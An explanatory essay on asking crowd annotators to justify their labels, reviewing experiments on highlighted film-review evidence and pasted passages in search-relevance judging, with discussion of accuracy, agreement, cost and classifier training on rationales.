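# Requiring annotators to give reasons for their judgments

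## What asking a rater for reasons involves

Annotation means labeling data so that researchers can use it to train or test a machine-learning system. A rater might read a film review and call it positive, or read two chatbot answers and pick the better one. Many raters are anonymous workers on crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where a small task pays a few cents. Some projects also require the rater to give a rationale, which is anything that supports the label. Requiring a rationale could change whether the label is right, what other people can do with it, and how well a model learns from labels and rationales together. These effects are easy to confuse, and a gain in one need not bring a gain in the others.

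In an experiment by Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), reported in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, workers judged how relevant a web page was to a search query. One query was "dogs for adoption", from someone hoping to find shelters, rescue groups and information about fees, and one page belonged to a place called Rooterville Sanctuary. If a worker only ticks "Probably Not Relevant", nobody can tell whether they read the page, misread the query or clicked at random. In the experiment the worker also had to paste a supporting passage, and chose "Rooterville Sanctuary. For adoption: pets, pig, pigs, piggy, piggies, pork", which makes the reason for the label clear. A second worker, writing freely, agreed that the searcher would probably not find the right animal there, since the sanctuary seemed to focus on pigs, "although they mention dogs". That last phrase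 shows that the second worker had noticed the evidence on the other side and discounted it, which the pasted passage does not show about the first.

### Choices in the design

The pasted line is an excerpt rationale, which the rater must mark in the item or copy from it. The written sentence is a free-text justification. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations for language tasks and sorted them into highlights (another name for excerpts), free text and structured explanations. An excerpt need not be text. For example, a rater who labels a photograph as a zoo could circle the cages.

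Researchers can use a program to confirm that an excerpt occurs on the page and to measure how much two workers' excerpts overlap. Free text lets raters cite the guidelines, bring in outside knowledge or point out that something is missing, which is hardest to do with an excerpt. One passage about dog rescue is enough to show that a page is relevant to that topic, but no single passage can show that the rest of the page never mentions it. Workers in the relevance experiment usually dealt with this by pasting a line that summarized the page, and some just typed "N/A".

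Kutlu and colleagues considered waiving the reason for pages labelled "not relevant" but kept it, partly because a waiver would have made "not relevant" the easier answer. In *X-MuTeST* (2026), a hate-speech dataset in Hindi, Telugu and English, annotators mark each word that indicates hate and mark nothing in a post they consider harmless, so a tired annotator has some incentive to find posts harmless. Kutlu and colleagues describe another team that tried a compromise, asking for an excerpt when a page was relevant and offering a menu of ready-made reasons when it was not.

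Kutlu and colleagues settled on a length of two or three sentences after several pilots. They worried that single keywords would turn judging into keyword-spotting, while a very long passage would save the next reader little time compared with reading the whole page. Even when the form is fixed, raters differ over what counts as evidence. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports agreement for a Portuguese dataset in which two experts marked offensive comments about politicians. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 0.75 on the labels and 0.62 on the words they highlighted.

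It is hard to decide whether to make a free-text reason compulsory. *How Crowdsourcable is Your Task?* (Eickhoff and de Vries, 2011) reports that cheats leave an optional box blank and paste generic text into a compulsory one. *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016), the first report of the relevance experiment, addresses this by requiring a rationale that is restricted in form and tied to the particular item.

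The reason can also come before or after the label, and psychological research on accountability suggests that the order matters. In *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) predicted how people would think when they had to justify their views to others. People who had not yet taken a position and did not know the audience's views would think flexibly and anticipate criticism. People already committed to a position would mostly defend it, and people who knew the audience's views would drift towards them. The experiment supported all three predictions. A form that asks for the label first puts the rater in the committed position, though a five-cent label is surely a weak commitment. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that the useful kind needs an audience people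 respect, which may not include an anonymous employer on a crowdsourcing site.

The researcher can check the reasons or discard them unread. Discarding them unread makes a useful experiment, because any improvement in the labels must then come from asking raters for reasons.

### How the requirement could change a label

Asking for reasons can improve judgments most directly by making workers read the page. A worker who has to paste a supporting passage must look for one, and may discover in the process that a page they thought was about dogs is about pigs. This would help honest workers as well as careless ones. But Kutlu and colleagues also suspect that good judges form a reason anyway and that the requirement only makes them write it down, in which case careful workers gain nothing.

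Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, recommended designing tasks so that a believable fake answer takes at least as much effort as an honest one. The recommendation came from a failed first experiment, in which they paid workers five cents to rate Wikipedia articles and compared the ratings with those of experienced Wikipedia administrators. Workers also had to write what improvements the article needed, mainly to prove that they had looked at it. Of 210 comments, 102 (48.6%) were useless, such as "None" or the same remark pasted under every article. In a second experiment, workers had to count the article's references, images and sections and supply four to six keywords before they rated it. Useless responses fell to 2.5%, and the median time rose from a minute and a half to just over four minutes. The correlation with the administrators' ratings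 rose from 0.50 to 0.66.

The drop in useless text is very large. The better correlation is weak evidence because, with only 14 articles, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The experiments also ran one after the other, and eight people gave 73% of the suspect responses in the first, so a few workers joining or leaving could explain much of the difference. Still, the first experiment shows that a compulsory text box does not prevent suspect responses by itself.

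McDonnell and colleagues think that asking for a copied passage guards against guessing better than asking workers to count images. A worker can count the images correctly and then guess the rating, but finding a plausible passage for a random label should take as much work as judging honestly. That seems right only if a person or program checks whether the passage supports the label. A worker can paste the opening sentences of any page in seconds, and they will pass a check that only looks for the text on the page.

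Requiring reasons may also warn workers that their labels could be checked. Kittur and colleagues suggested that checkable questions lead workers to expect scrutiny, and McDonnell and colleagues expected rationales to discourage cheating in the same way, even if nobody inspected them. An experimenter could isolate this effect by telling some workers that an auditor will review their labels, without asking them for reasons. If their labels improved as much as those of the workers who pasted passages, the search for evidence would have added little.

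Requiring reasons may also make some workers leave. Eickhoff and de Vries judged 38% of workers on a routine relevance task to be cheating, against 2% on an unfamiliar task that called for more thought, and concluded that demanding work deters cheats. However, the two tasks differed in many other ways. Han, Roitero and colleagues (2019), in *All Those Wasted Hours*, tracked departures directly in a relevance task that required a written justification for each of eight documents. Workers completed 7,067 of these tasks and abandoned 11,563. Those who left had agreed with experts far less than those who finished (0.33 against 0.74, where 1 is perfect), partly because workers who kept failing the quality checks at the end could not submit. Two-thirds of the departures came before the worker had judged any documents, which suggests that people were weighing the effort against the pay. The writing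 may have put many of them off, but every worker was asked to do it, so its effect on departures is unknown. In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues found that adding quality checks raised abandonment from 47% to 92%.

If weak workers leave, the labels get better even though nobody has judged any page more carefully. Someone buying labels may be happy with that, but the improvement isn't evidence that giving reasons improves judgment.

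Requiring reasons could make labels worse if raters drift towards whichever label is easiest to support. It could also have no effect, because the rater may choose the label at a glance and then write a reason to fit. Psychologists have evidence that people sincerely offer such post-hoc reasons, and the written reason would look the same whether or not it had influenced the judgment. The requirement could still improve labels when the reasons are post hoc, because a worker who knows they must supply a supporting passage may look more carefully, even if the passage they end up pasting had no influence on the decision. A worker may also report the real reason for a label that they would have given without the requirement.

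### Accuracy, agreement and voting

Accuracy is the share of labels that match the gold label, the answer that researchers treat as correct, usually an expert's. Gold labels can be wrong, or at least hard to explain. In a pilot for the relevance experiment, the crowd agreed with a researcher who had judged the pages blind, and both disagreed with the official gold labels. Kutlu and colleagues never worked out why and switched to a different collection. They say that reasons attached to the gold labels might have explained the disagreement.

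Researchers also measure how often raters agree with each other, which requires no gold. Raw agreement flatters everyone, because two people ticking boxes at random will sometimes coincide. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed share of items on which the raters agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If two raters each call 50 of 100 pages relevant and agree on 80, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If each instead calls 90 pages relevant and they still agree on 80, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is about −0.11, which means they agree slightly less often than they would by chance.

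Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss' kappa handles more. Krippendorff's alpha, which Han and colleagues used, also handles missing labels. By convention, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial", but high agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *X-MuTeST*, annotators redid the dataset after extra guidance sessions, and agreement rose. They may have become better at recognising hate speech, or only better at applying the same guidelines.

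Most projects collect several labels per item and take a majority vote. If five raters are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. Paying for more raters is therefore a serious alternative to paying for reasons. The Dawid-Skene method weights the votes instead of counting them equally. It estimates each rater's error rates from the pattern of agreement across the whole dataset, uses them to re-estimate the correct labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. It has little data on a rater who labels only a few items.

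### What a fair test needs

A fair test randomly assigns workers to two groups that label the same items, with only one group giving reasons. If workers choose their own tasks, those who pick the longer one may differ from the rest. When Kittur and colleagues wrote, random assignment was hard to arrange on Mechanical Turk itself, but they noted that researchers could recruit workers there and run the study on their own server.

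Equal and unequal pay can both distort a comparison between ratings given with and without reasons. If pay per item is equal, the version with reasons is a worse deal for anyone who takes longer to complete it, but higher pay for that version may attract different people. Kutlu and colleagues paid five cents for either version and acknowledged that some workers might have avoided the one with rationales, abandoned it or rushed. An experimenter should at least record pay and time, and ideally vary the pay.

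Annotators speed up as they work, which makes it harder to measure how much time giving reasons adds. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the median gap between one label and the next fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth. Comparing beginners who give reasons with veterans who do not would therefore exaggerate the added time. Average times can also fall because slow workers quit, so Kutlu and colleagues followed the same experienced workers from their first task to their twentieth.

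Random assignment does not help much if people then leave one group faster than the other. *The pitfall of experimenting on the web* (Zhou and Fishbach, 2016) shows how misleading this can be, using a related experiment. The researchers asked 198 people for their position on gun control, had half of them explain it in writing, and asked again. Of those asked to explain, 36% quit, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody quit the other group. As *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less* (Collins) recounts, the raw results suggested that explaining a view makes people more favourable to gun restrictions, but the dropouts could have produced that result without anyone changing their mind.

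An annotation study can go wrong in the same way if careless workers quit when they see the box for reasons. The experimenter has to count everyone who started in each group and, if possible, keep the labels that workers gave before quitting. Crowdsourcing platforms pass on only the work that people submit, so Han and colleagues had to log workers' actions on their own server.

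## Highlighting evidence in movie reviews

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, proposed that annotators highlight evidence for their labels so that a classifier could learn from fewer examples. A classifier that learns only from labels needs many reviews to work out which words make a review positive and which merely appear in it. Highlights identify some of the words that matter. They also hoped that highlighting would take little extra effort, since someone who has read a review closely enough to label it has already found some evidence and only has to mark it.

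The study used 2,000 film reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), half positive and half negative. Bo Pang and Lillian Lee had earlier labeled the reviews based on the reviewers' own ratings, keeping only those with a clearly high or low rating. Classifying the reviews still takes some judgment, because most of them mix praise, criticism and plot summary, and a mostly critical review can end up recommending the film.

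Annotators had to highlight the main passages "that would tell someone to see the movie" in a positive review, or whatever would put someone off in a negative one. The examples they saw included "the romance was enchanting" for positive reviews and "Yawn. Yawn. Yawn." for negative ones. They had to mark enough to support the label convincingly, but they could skim plot summaries and did not need to reread a paragraph to look for more.

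### How long highlighting takes

To measure how long each task took, the researchers drew 150 reviews at random and split them into three sets of 50. Annotators only labelled the reviews in the first set, highlighted evidence for the correct labels they were given in the second, and did both the labelling and the highlighting in the third. Two of the researchers (AX and AY) did a pilot first. Two paid students (A1 and A2) then worked under more controlled conditions, switching between the tasks so that practice would not favour any one of them.

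| Annotator | Label only (min/KB) | Highlights only (min/KB) | Both (min/KB) | Both ÷ label only | Highlights per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (student) | 0.252 | 0.396 | 0.399 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| A2 (student) | 0.112 | 0.537 | 0.505 | 4.5 | 10.1 |
| AX (author) | 0.150 | 0.242 | 0.288 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| AY (author) | 0.422 | 0.626 | 1.01 | 2.4 | 11.4 |

Times are in minutes per kilobyte of text, and a review averaged about four kilobytes. Three of the annotators took roughly twice as long when they also highlighted, and A2 took 4.5 times as long. A2's ratio was high because A2 was the fastest at plain labeling, at about 28 seconds a review, and marked twice as many phrases as A1. By a rough calculation from these figures, highlighting added 5 to 13 seconds per phrase for all four annotators. The extra time therefore depends a good deal on how many phrases people mark. Practised workers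 in the search-relevance experiment, who had only a short passage to copy, hardly slowed down.

*Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) later summarised the timing result as a doubling. That summary leaves out A2, one of only two annotators who had not co-written the study.

Annotators took less time to label reviews and highlight evidence together than to do the two tasks separately. A1 needed 0.399 minutes per kilobyte for the combined task, against a total of 0.648 for the separate tasks, a saving of 38%. The saving was 22% for A2 and 27% for AX, but only 4% for AY. Zaidan and colleagues explain the savings by noting that an annotator has to read the review anyway to choose a label.

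Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, did not find this saving when they timed workers on Mechanical Turk. They used 200 movie reviews, with three workers on each, and the reviews were so short that there was little reading to save. Labeling took 141 seconds per review, highlighting evidence for a known label took 110, and doing both took 263. Adding highlights multiplied the labeling time by 1.9, close to the earlier doubling, but doing both tasks together took 12 seconds longer than doing them separately.

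The absolute times look too long. Joshi and colleagues paid 25 cents per label, which at 141 seconds comes to about $6.40 an hour, yet they report paying at least $16 an hour. Perhaps the clock ran while workers were idle, or each figure combines the time of several workers. The ratios may still be right if the same thing inflated all three figures.

Marking every piece of evidence takes longer still. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets with human highlights and, for some of them, paid people to mark all the evidence in a sample of documents. A movie review took 5 minutes on average, compared with one to about four minutes for the label and highlights in the 2007 study. Wikipedia passages with a yes-or-no question took 21 minutes, which the researchers had not expected, so the $1.50 pay came to little more than $4 an hour. Medical professionals needed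 31 minutes for an article reporting a clinical trial, at an average cost of $13. DeYoung and colleagues did not time anyone labeling these documents without highlights, so the figures don't show how much thorough highlighting slowed annotators down.

### What happened to the labels

The 2007 study cannot show whether highlighting makes labels more accurate. Zaidan and colleagues report the annotators' accuracy only as a range, 92% to 97%, across the label-only and combined tasks. Separate figures would not have helped much, because the tasks used different reviews and each had only 50, so one mistake changes the score by two points. Annotators who were already right at least 92% of the time also had little room to improve.

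In the training experiment, one author (A0) highlighted 1,800 reviews knowing the correct label for each, and the classifier learned from those labels rather than from anyone's judgment of the reviews. Any gain in the classifier therefore came from adding highlights to labels that were already correct, and does not show that annotators judge better when they have to highlight.

Joshi and colleagues come closer to testing the labels, because they report agreement with and without highlighting. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 among workers who only labeled and 0.70 among those who also highlighted. There is no sign that highlighting made workers more consistent, and the small drop could easily be chance. The drop also doesn't mean that the labels got worse, since the label-only workers may have agreed on more mistakes. The researchers had also removed workers who submitted empty or low-effort answers.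 If highlighting helps mainly by making careless people read, this filter would have hidden much of the benefit.

### Whether people highlight the same evidence

Zaidan and colleagues counted a highlight as shared if another annotator had marked any part of it. By this generous standard, 91% of A1's highlights and 76% of AY's were shared. A2 marked 70% of the phrases A1 chose, but A1 marked only 42% of A2's, mostly because A2 highlighted more. People seem to find the same striking phrases but differ in how many others they mark.

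Annotators can also highlight the same words as support for opposite labels. AX highlighted "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as support for a positive label, and AY wrongly marked part of it as support for a negative one. This happened with four of AX's highlights, so overlapping highlights do not guarantee that two annotators read the review the same way.

In ERASER, agreement on which words to highlight in movie reviews reached a kappa of 0.71, but DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority that included that annotator, which inflates the score. How much people mark also depends heavily on their instructions. The original highlights cover 7% to 9% of the words in the reviews, but people who had to mark all the evidence covered 19%. A model that picks out a phrase missing from the original highlights may therefore have found real evidence that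 the annotator did not need to mark.

In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) looked for differences between social groups. They recruited younger (under 36) and older (over 37) Black, Latino and white annotators for two sentiment datasets and one set of common-sense questions. After exclusions, 744 people remained, and each judged about ten items. Unlike A0, these annotators chose their own labels before marking the evidence, because the researchers thought people are bad at explaining other people's choices.

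Jakobsen and colleagues compared highlights only on items that all six groups had given the same label, so that disagreement over labels would not affect the comparison. This left 152 of 263 movie-review sentences, 209 of 480 product and service reviews, and 161 of 500 common-sense questions. The highlights still differed between groups. Younger Black annotators' highlights overlapped least with the others' on the sentiment tasks, and white annotators' highlights were on average the most similar to everyone else's.

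However, only one person from each group judged each item, so personal style is hard to separate from group membership. Highlight length may also explain part of the gap, since a person who marks fewer words has fewer chances to overlap with others. On the movie sentences, younger Black annotators marked 25% of the words and younger white annotators marked 33%. But on the product reviews, younger Black annotators marked slightly more than average, so length cannot be the whole explanation. If the differences are real, training a model on one group's highlights could teach it that group's idea of evidence, even where everyone agrees on the label.

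### Training a classifier on highlights

Zaidan and colleagues used a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier at the time. It gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and classifies the review as positive if the total is above zero. Its only input was whether each of 17,744 words and punctuation marks occurred in the review.

To use the highlights, the researchers deleted one highlighted phrase from a training review and kept the rest as a "contrast" version. A review with eight highlights gave eight such versions. A good classifier should be less confident about a positive review once "the romance was enchanting" is gone. It need not change its answer, because plenty of other evidence may remain. Training therefore has two requirements:

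yᵢ (w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ

yᵢ (w · xᵢ − w · vᵢⱼ) ≥ μ (1 − ξᵢⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the original review as a list of the words it contains, and vᵢⱼ is the same review without its j-th highlighted phrase. The label yᵢ is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The word weights are w, and w · xᵢ is the review's score. The first line is the usual requirement that the score fall clearly on the correct side of zero. The second requires that removing the phrase lower a positive review's score, or raise a negative review's score, by at least μ. Each ξ is at least zero and allows for a shortfall, since some reviews and highlights will not meet these requirements.

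Suppose a positive review scores 1.4, and μ is 0.2. If the score falls to 1.1 without the phrase, the drop of 0.3 is large enough. If it only falls to 1.35, the drop is 0.05 and the allowance has to be 0.75. Training looks for the weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ + C_contrast Σ ξᵢⱼ

The first term keeps the weights small, which stops the classifier from relying too much on a few words. C sets the penalty for missing the ordinary target, and C_contrast sets the penalty for missing the highlight target. The researchers chose C, C_contrast and μ by trying values on the training reviews.

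In practice, the second requirement affects only some of the highlighted words. Deleting "the romance was enchanting" removes "enchanting" from the list, but "the" and "was" almost certainly occur elsewhere in the review and stay. The requirement therefore raises the weight of "enchanting", and perhaps of "romance", and the annotator doesn't need to be told how the classifier works.

With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2% on 200 reviews not used in training. This removed about a third of the errors, though that was only seven or eight reviews. The accuracies are averages over nine overlapping training sets, and the difference was statistically significant.

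They also trained ordinary classifiers on altered reviews. A classifier trained on reviews with the highlighted phrases removed did significantly worse than one trained on full reviews, so A0 had marked a lot of the useful evidence. A classifier trained on only the highlighted phrases did even worse. The unmarked text evidently contains many weaker clues that a classifier can use but that a person would not bother to mark or might not notice. The contrast method probably did best because it keeps the whole review and uses the highlights as hints.

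Zaidan and Eisner then tried a method that models how each annotator highlights. It chooses word weights θ and a description of the annotator's style φ that together make the following product as large as possible, apart from a term that keeps both sets of numbers small:

∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) · p(rᵢ | xᵢ, yᵢ, θ, φ)

The first factor is the probability of the correct label, as in an ordinary classifier. The second is the probability that this annotator would have produced the highlights rᵢ. The style φ covers habits such as stopping at a comma or marking long phrases, so the method can attribute some highlighted words to habit. If an annotator marked "enchanting", giving the word a high weight makes that highlight more probable, so training on the highlights raises the weight. The researchers did not let the method learn directly that annotators tend to mark a particular word, such as "great",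 because that would have predicted the highlights better without teaching the classifier anything about the word.

They also had to reduce the influence of the highlights, typically to between 1/50 and 1/300 of full strength, because a hundred reviews contain only a hundred labels but about 74,000 words that are either marked or unmarked. With the highlights at full strength, the method got better at predicting highlights but noticeably worse at classifying reviews.

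With 100 training reviews, this method raised accuracy from 71% to 76% using A0's highlights. Highlights from three new annotators raised it from 70–73% to 74–77%, so the benefit does not depend on one author's way of highlighting. Fitting the highlighting style to the annotator who made the highlights usually helped.

### Highlights or more labels

An annotator who spends twice as long on each review labels half as many. The 2007 learning curves, which show accuracy at different amounts of training data, allow a rough comparison:

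| Training reviews | No highlights | Half with highlights | All with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

If highlighting doubles the annotation time, 800 reviews with highlights take as long as 1,600 without. Accuracy is 89.3% with the highlights and 88.5% with the plain labels, a difference of less than two reviews out of the 200 in the test. Highlighting only half of the 800 looks more efficient. It gives 89.2% in the time needed for 1,200 plain labels, and it would still take no longer than 1,600 labels if highlighting tripled the time. At A2's speed, though, this would take as long as 2,200 plain labels, more than the whole dataset.

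The comparison is rough because nobody reports how long A0 took over the 1,800 reviews. Zaidan and colleagues say they had not shown that adding highlights helps significantly more than adding reviews. They did find that additional labels alone were bringing smaller and smaller gains while highlights still helped, so the case for highlighting is stronger once a project has plenty of labels. Labels for film reviews cost almost nothing because reviewers supply ratings themselves, so the trade-off matters more in tasks where someone must be paid to read and label each text.

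Joshi and colleagues directly compared labeling alone with labeling plus highlighting. They started with 1,000 labeled reviews and used their own timings to calculate how much more annotation could be done in a given number of hours. In 48 hours, annotators could label 1,229 more reviews, or label and highlight 657. On a separate set of IMDb reviews, accuracy rose from 88.0% to 89.7% with the extra labels alone and to 89.8% with labels and highlights. The two methods did about equally well, as expected from the 2007 curves when highlighting roughly doubles the time.

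They also tried adding highlights to the reviews they already had. On datasets from other sources, half an hour of highlighting helped about as much on average as 24 hours of labeling new reviews, and they recommend it for small budgets. Half an hour is enough to highlight only 16 reviews. It is hard to believe that this helps as much as 615 new labels, and with only three training runs per condition and large differences between runs, the result could well be due to chance. In a related test, highlighting a random 5% of the training reviews worked better than highlighting a random 50%, which also suggests noise.

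### Whether the highlights need to come from people

Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010), in *Automatically generating annotator rationales to improve sentiment classification*, repeated the contrast method with highlights chosen by a program. They used OpinionFinder, which marks positive and negative expressions, and extended each expression to the full sentence. They kept only the sentences whose sentiment matched the known label of the training review. They made a second set of highlights with a list of about 8,000 positive, negative and neutral words, and a third by picking a quarter of the sentences at random.

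| Source of highlights | Accuracy on movie reviews |
|---|---|
| None | 88.56% |
| Random sentences | 90.00% |
| Word list | 91.39% |
| Human annotator | 91.61% |
| OpinionFinder | 91.78% |
| OpinionFinder and human combined | 92.50% |

The program's highlights were as useful as the human ones, although the two overlapped only moderately. Random sentences gave almost half the gain that human highlights did. A random sentence from a positive review probably leans positive more often than not, so even a random choice carries some information. On shorter product reviews, random sentences worked as well as those chosen by more sophisticated methods, and Yessenalina and colleagues suspect that almost any sentence in such a review is evidence.

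Some of the human highlights may even have made the classifier's predictions worse. In a positive review, the human annotator marked "impossible to hate", which makes sense to a reader but is just a set of negative words to a classifier that ignores word order. OpinionFinder left it out. Still, combining the two sources beat using human highlights alone by a statistically significant margin, so they were not interchangeable. Sentiment analysis also has unusually many word lists and tools, whereas no ready-made list would pick out the line about pigs for a search query about adopting dogs.

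The same pattern appears with neural language models, which do consider word order. Joshi and colleagues calculated how much each word contributed to a model's answer and added a penalty during training when those scores differed from the human highlights. On new reviews from the dataset used for training, the penalty made no significant difference in any of the 18 versions they tried. On reviews from elsewhere, some versions helped a lot. One of the better ones raised accuracy from 92.1% to 94.6% on restaurant reviews and from 89.8% to 95.5% on the long movie reviews from the 2007 study. Another lowered accuracy on the movie reviews to 74.7%, so the gains depend on which version is used.

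Joshi and colleagues then replaced the human highlights with words from two sentiment lexicons. The better version scored 94.1% on the restaurant reviews and 95.8% on the movie reviews, about the same as with human highlights. The lexicons were less reliable on artificial sentences written to test particular skills. For ordinary sentiment, though, it is hard to justify paying people to highlight reviews just to make a classifier more accurate.

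Medical text requires more expertise, and a sentiment lexicon won't work there. Metzner, Gao and Herrmannova (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, tested highlights from clinical reports as extra training data for transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. The highlights could improve performance when the models already had plenty of data, but gave inconsistent results when data were scarce, although the original hope was that highlights would let models learn from fewer examples. Models trained on additional reports consistently did better than models trained on highlights. The highlights also made models only slightly better at picking out the evidence that people had marked. The study used specialised classifiers, so highlights might still be useful to a large general-purpose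 model. But a hospital that can afford either would do better to label more reports, unless highlighting an old report is much cheaper than labelling a new one.

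## Copying a supporting passage when judging search results

The film-review annotators made too few mistakes for highlighting to improve their labels much. McDonnell and colleagues tested a similar requirement on much less reliable labels in their search-relevance experiment. Workers rated each page, and in one of the two versions of the task they also copied a short passage to support their rating. The experiment, which Kutlu and colleagues later analysed at greater length, remains the most direct comparison of labels with and without reasons.

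The gold labels came from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which has run shared tests of search engines since 1992 and employs trained assessors to judge pages. The researchers chose 700 pages from TREC's 2009 web test, covering 43 search topics, and collected five judgments of every page in each version of the task. TREC had labeled 54% of these pages relevant, so a worker who always answered "relevant" would score 54%.

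Workers read a description of what the searcher wanted and chose between "Definitely Not Relevant", "Probably Not Relevant", "Probably Relevant" and "Definitely Relevant". With no middle option, unsure workers had to lean one way. The researchers let anyone take part and used no test questions to screen people out. They also kept the instructions short, because detailed ones had frustrated workers in the pilots and made them less sure of their answers. If the text of a page had no bearing on the judgment, as with a page of maps, workers could type a fixed sentence saying so, which they did about 10% of the time.

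Workers saw the live pages because TREC's saved copies often displayed badly. Pages could have changed since 2009, so one of the researchers judged 200 of them without seeing TREC's official labels and matched those labels on 95%. Most of the official labels therefore still fitted, and 95% is roughly the best score one could expect from a crowd.

### Accuracy with the passages ignored

| Version | One worker | Five workers, majority vote | Five workers, Dawid-Skene |
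|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant or not, no passage | 65% | 84% | 86% |
| Relevant or not, with passage | 80% | 92% | 92% |
| Three levels, no passage | 47% | 74% | 75% |
| Three levels, with passage | 64% | 84% | 84% |

The researchers did not use the passages in calculating these scores. On the yes-or-no question, five workers voting without passages got about 112 of the 700 pages wrong, while five who copied passages got about 56 wrong. Passages also improved the three-level scores, which distinguish relevant pages from highly relevant ones. The gain did not depend on that distinction, since it remained when the researchers merged the two levels.

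Workers who copied passages also agreed with each other more. Fleiss' kappa on the yes-or-no question was 0.79 with passages and 0.61 without, but these values look too high for the accuracy figures. Voting corrects mistakes only when workers are split. If five workers split 3–2 and the majority is right, the vote scores 40 points above the workers' average accuracy, and 60% of the pairs of workers disagree. If they split 4–1, the vote gains 20 points and 40% of the pairs disagree. Voting raised accuracy with passages by 12 points, from 80% to 92%, so at least 18% of pairs must have disagreed, which limits kappa to about 0.64. The same reasoning gives at most 0.43 without passages. Either the researchers calculated kappa differently than they describe, or one of the other figures is wrong. Agreement plausibly still rose, since more accurate workers should agree more.

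### Time and cost

Workers who completed at least 20 tasks eventually needed 29 seconds per page when they had to copy a passage and 27 when they didn't, a far smaller difference than the doubling in the film-review study. They were much slower at first in both versions, apparently taking minutes per page, but sped up faster in the version without passages. McDonnell and colleagues think this is because plain relevance judging is a common task on Mechanical Turk and many workers already knew it.

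Only 8% of the roughly 415 people in each version, or about 33, reached 20 tasks. Those 33 did about half of the judgments, roughly 50 each. The other 380 or so averaged fewer than five each, so they did most of their work in the slow early phase. The two-second difference therefore applies to at most half of the judgments, and neither paper gives an average time for everyone else.

A 2020 study by Han and colleagues, *Crowd Worker Strategies in Relevance Judgment Tasks*, gives some independent support for the effect of practice. The researchers interviewed workers and logged their clicks and keystrokes as they judged pages and wrote justifications. According to Kutlu and colleagues' summary, all workers sped up as they completed more tasks. The study also found that frequently used shortcuts let workers finish faster. Keyboard shortcuts make copying a passage quicker, so part of the improvement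 may have come from faster text handling rather than faster judging.

At five cents for every judgment, and ignoring Amazon's fees, the options for one page compare as follows:

| Judgments per page | Pay | Time for practised workers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with a passage | 5 cents | 29 seconds | 80% |
| Three with passages | 15 cents | 87 seconds | nearly 90% |
| Five without passages | 25 cents | 135 seconds | 84% |
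| Five with passages | 25 cents | 145 seconds | 92% |

At five cents per judgment, three judgments with passages for each of 1,000 pages cost $150 and five plain judgments cost $250, and the cheaper set is more accurate. If fair pay for a judgment with a passage is ten cents, which is what the researchers paid in their pilot, the three would cost $300. That would also buy six plain judgments per page, an option nobody tested. The original two sets cost the same when a judgment with a passage pays about 8.3 cents, two-thirds more than a plain one. Fair pay for practised workers is well below that, but for newcomers it might not be. At five cents a page, someone who takes two minutes per page earns $1.50 an hour, compared with about $6 for a practised worker.

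### Whether the passages caused the gain

The passage version paid no more for what looked like extra work, which may have discouraged some workers. Han, Roitero and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Task Abandonment in Crowdsourcing*, surveyed 100 Mechanical Turk workers about why they give up on tasks. About 71% said pay had a strong influence, and nearly 65% said the time a task takes did. If impatient workers left the passage version for these reasons, some of its gain came from their absence. Workers who stayed but rushed would have hidden part of any benefit. McDonnell and colleagues call the comparison an A/B test, but neither paper describes random assignment or reports how many people opened each version and left.

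The pilot is some evidence that the pattern did not depend on underpaying people for the extra work. Workers earned ten cents for a judgment with a passage and five for one without, and the researchers saw essentially the same trends as in the main experiment. However, the pilot covered only 70 pages, with eight judgments of each page per version, and its gold labels were the ones the researchers could not explain. The higher pay may also have attracted different workers.

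Kutlu and colleagues checked whether the passage version had drawn more experienced workers. They had lost much of the data by then, so the check covers only 43% of the judgments. Workers who had done at least 20 tasks scored 78.5% with passages and 63% without. The rest scored 74.7% and 61.5%. Experienced workers did about three-quarters of the judging in both versions, so a different mix of experience does not explain the gain. However, they did only about half of the judging in the full data, so the surviving part is not representative. "Experienced" also just means having done many tasks in this experiment, which a careless worker can do too.

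The researchers suspect that good judges form a reason anyway, which would explain why practised workers took similar times on both versions of the task. But that is hard to reconcile with experienced workers scoring 15.5 points higher when they had to copy a passage. Workers who must find a passage may spend the same half-minute more carefully, or the two versions may have retained different workers, some more careful than others.

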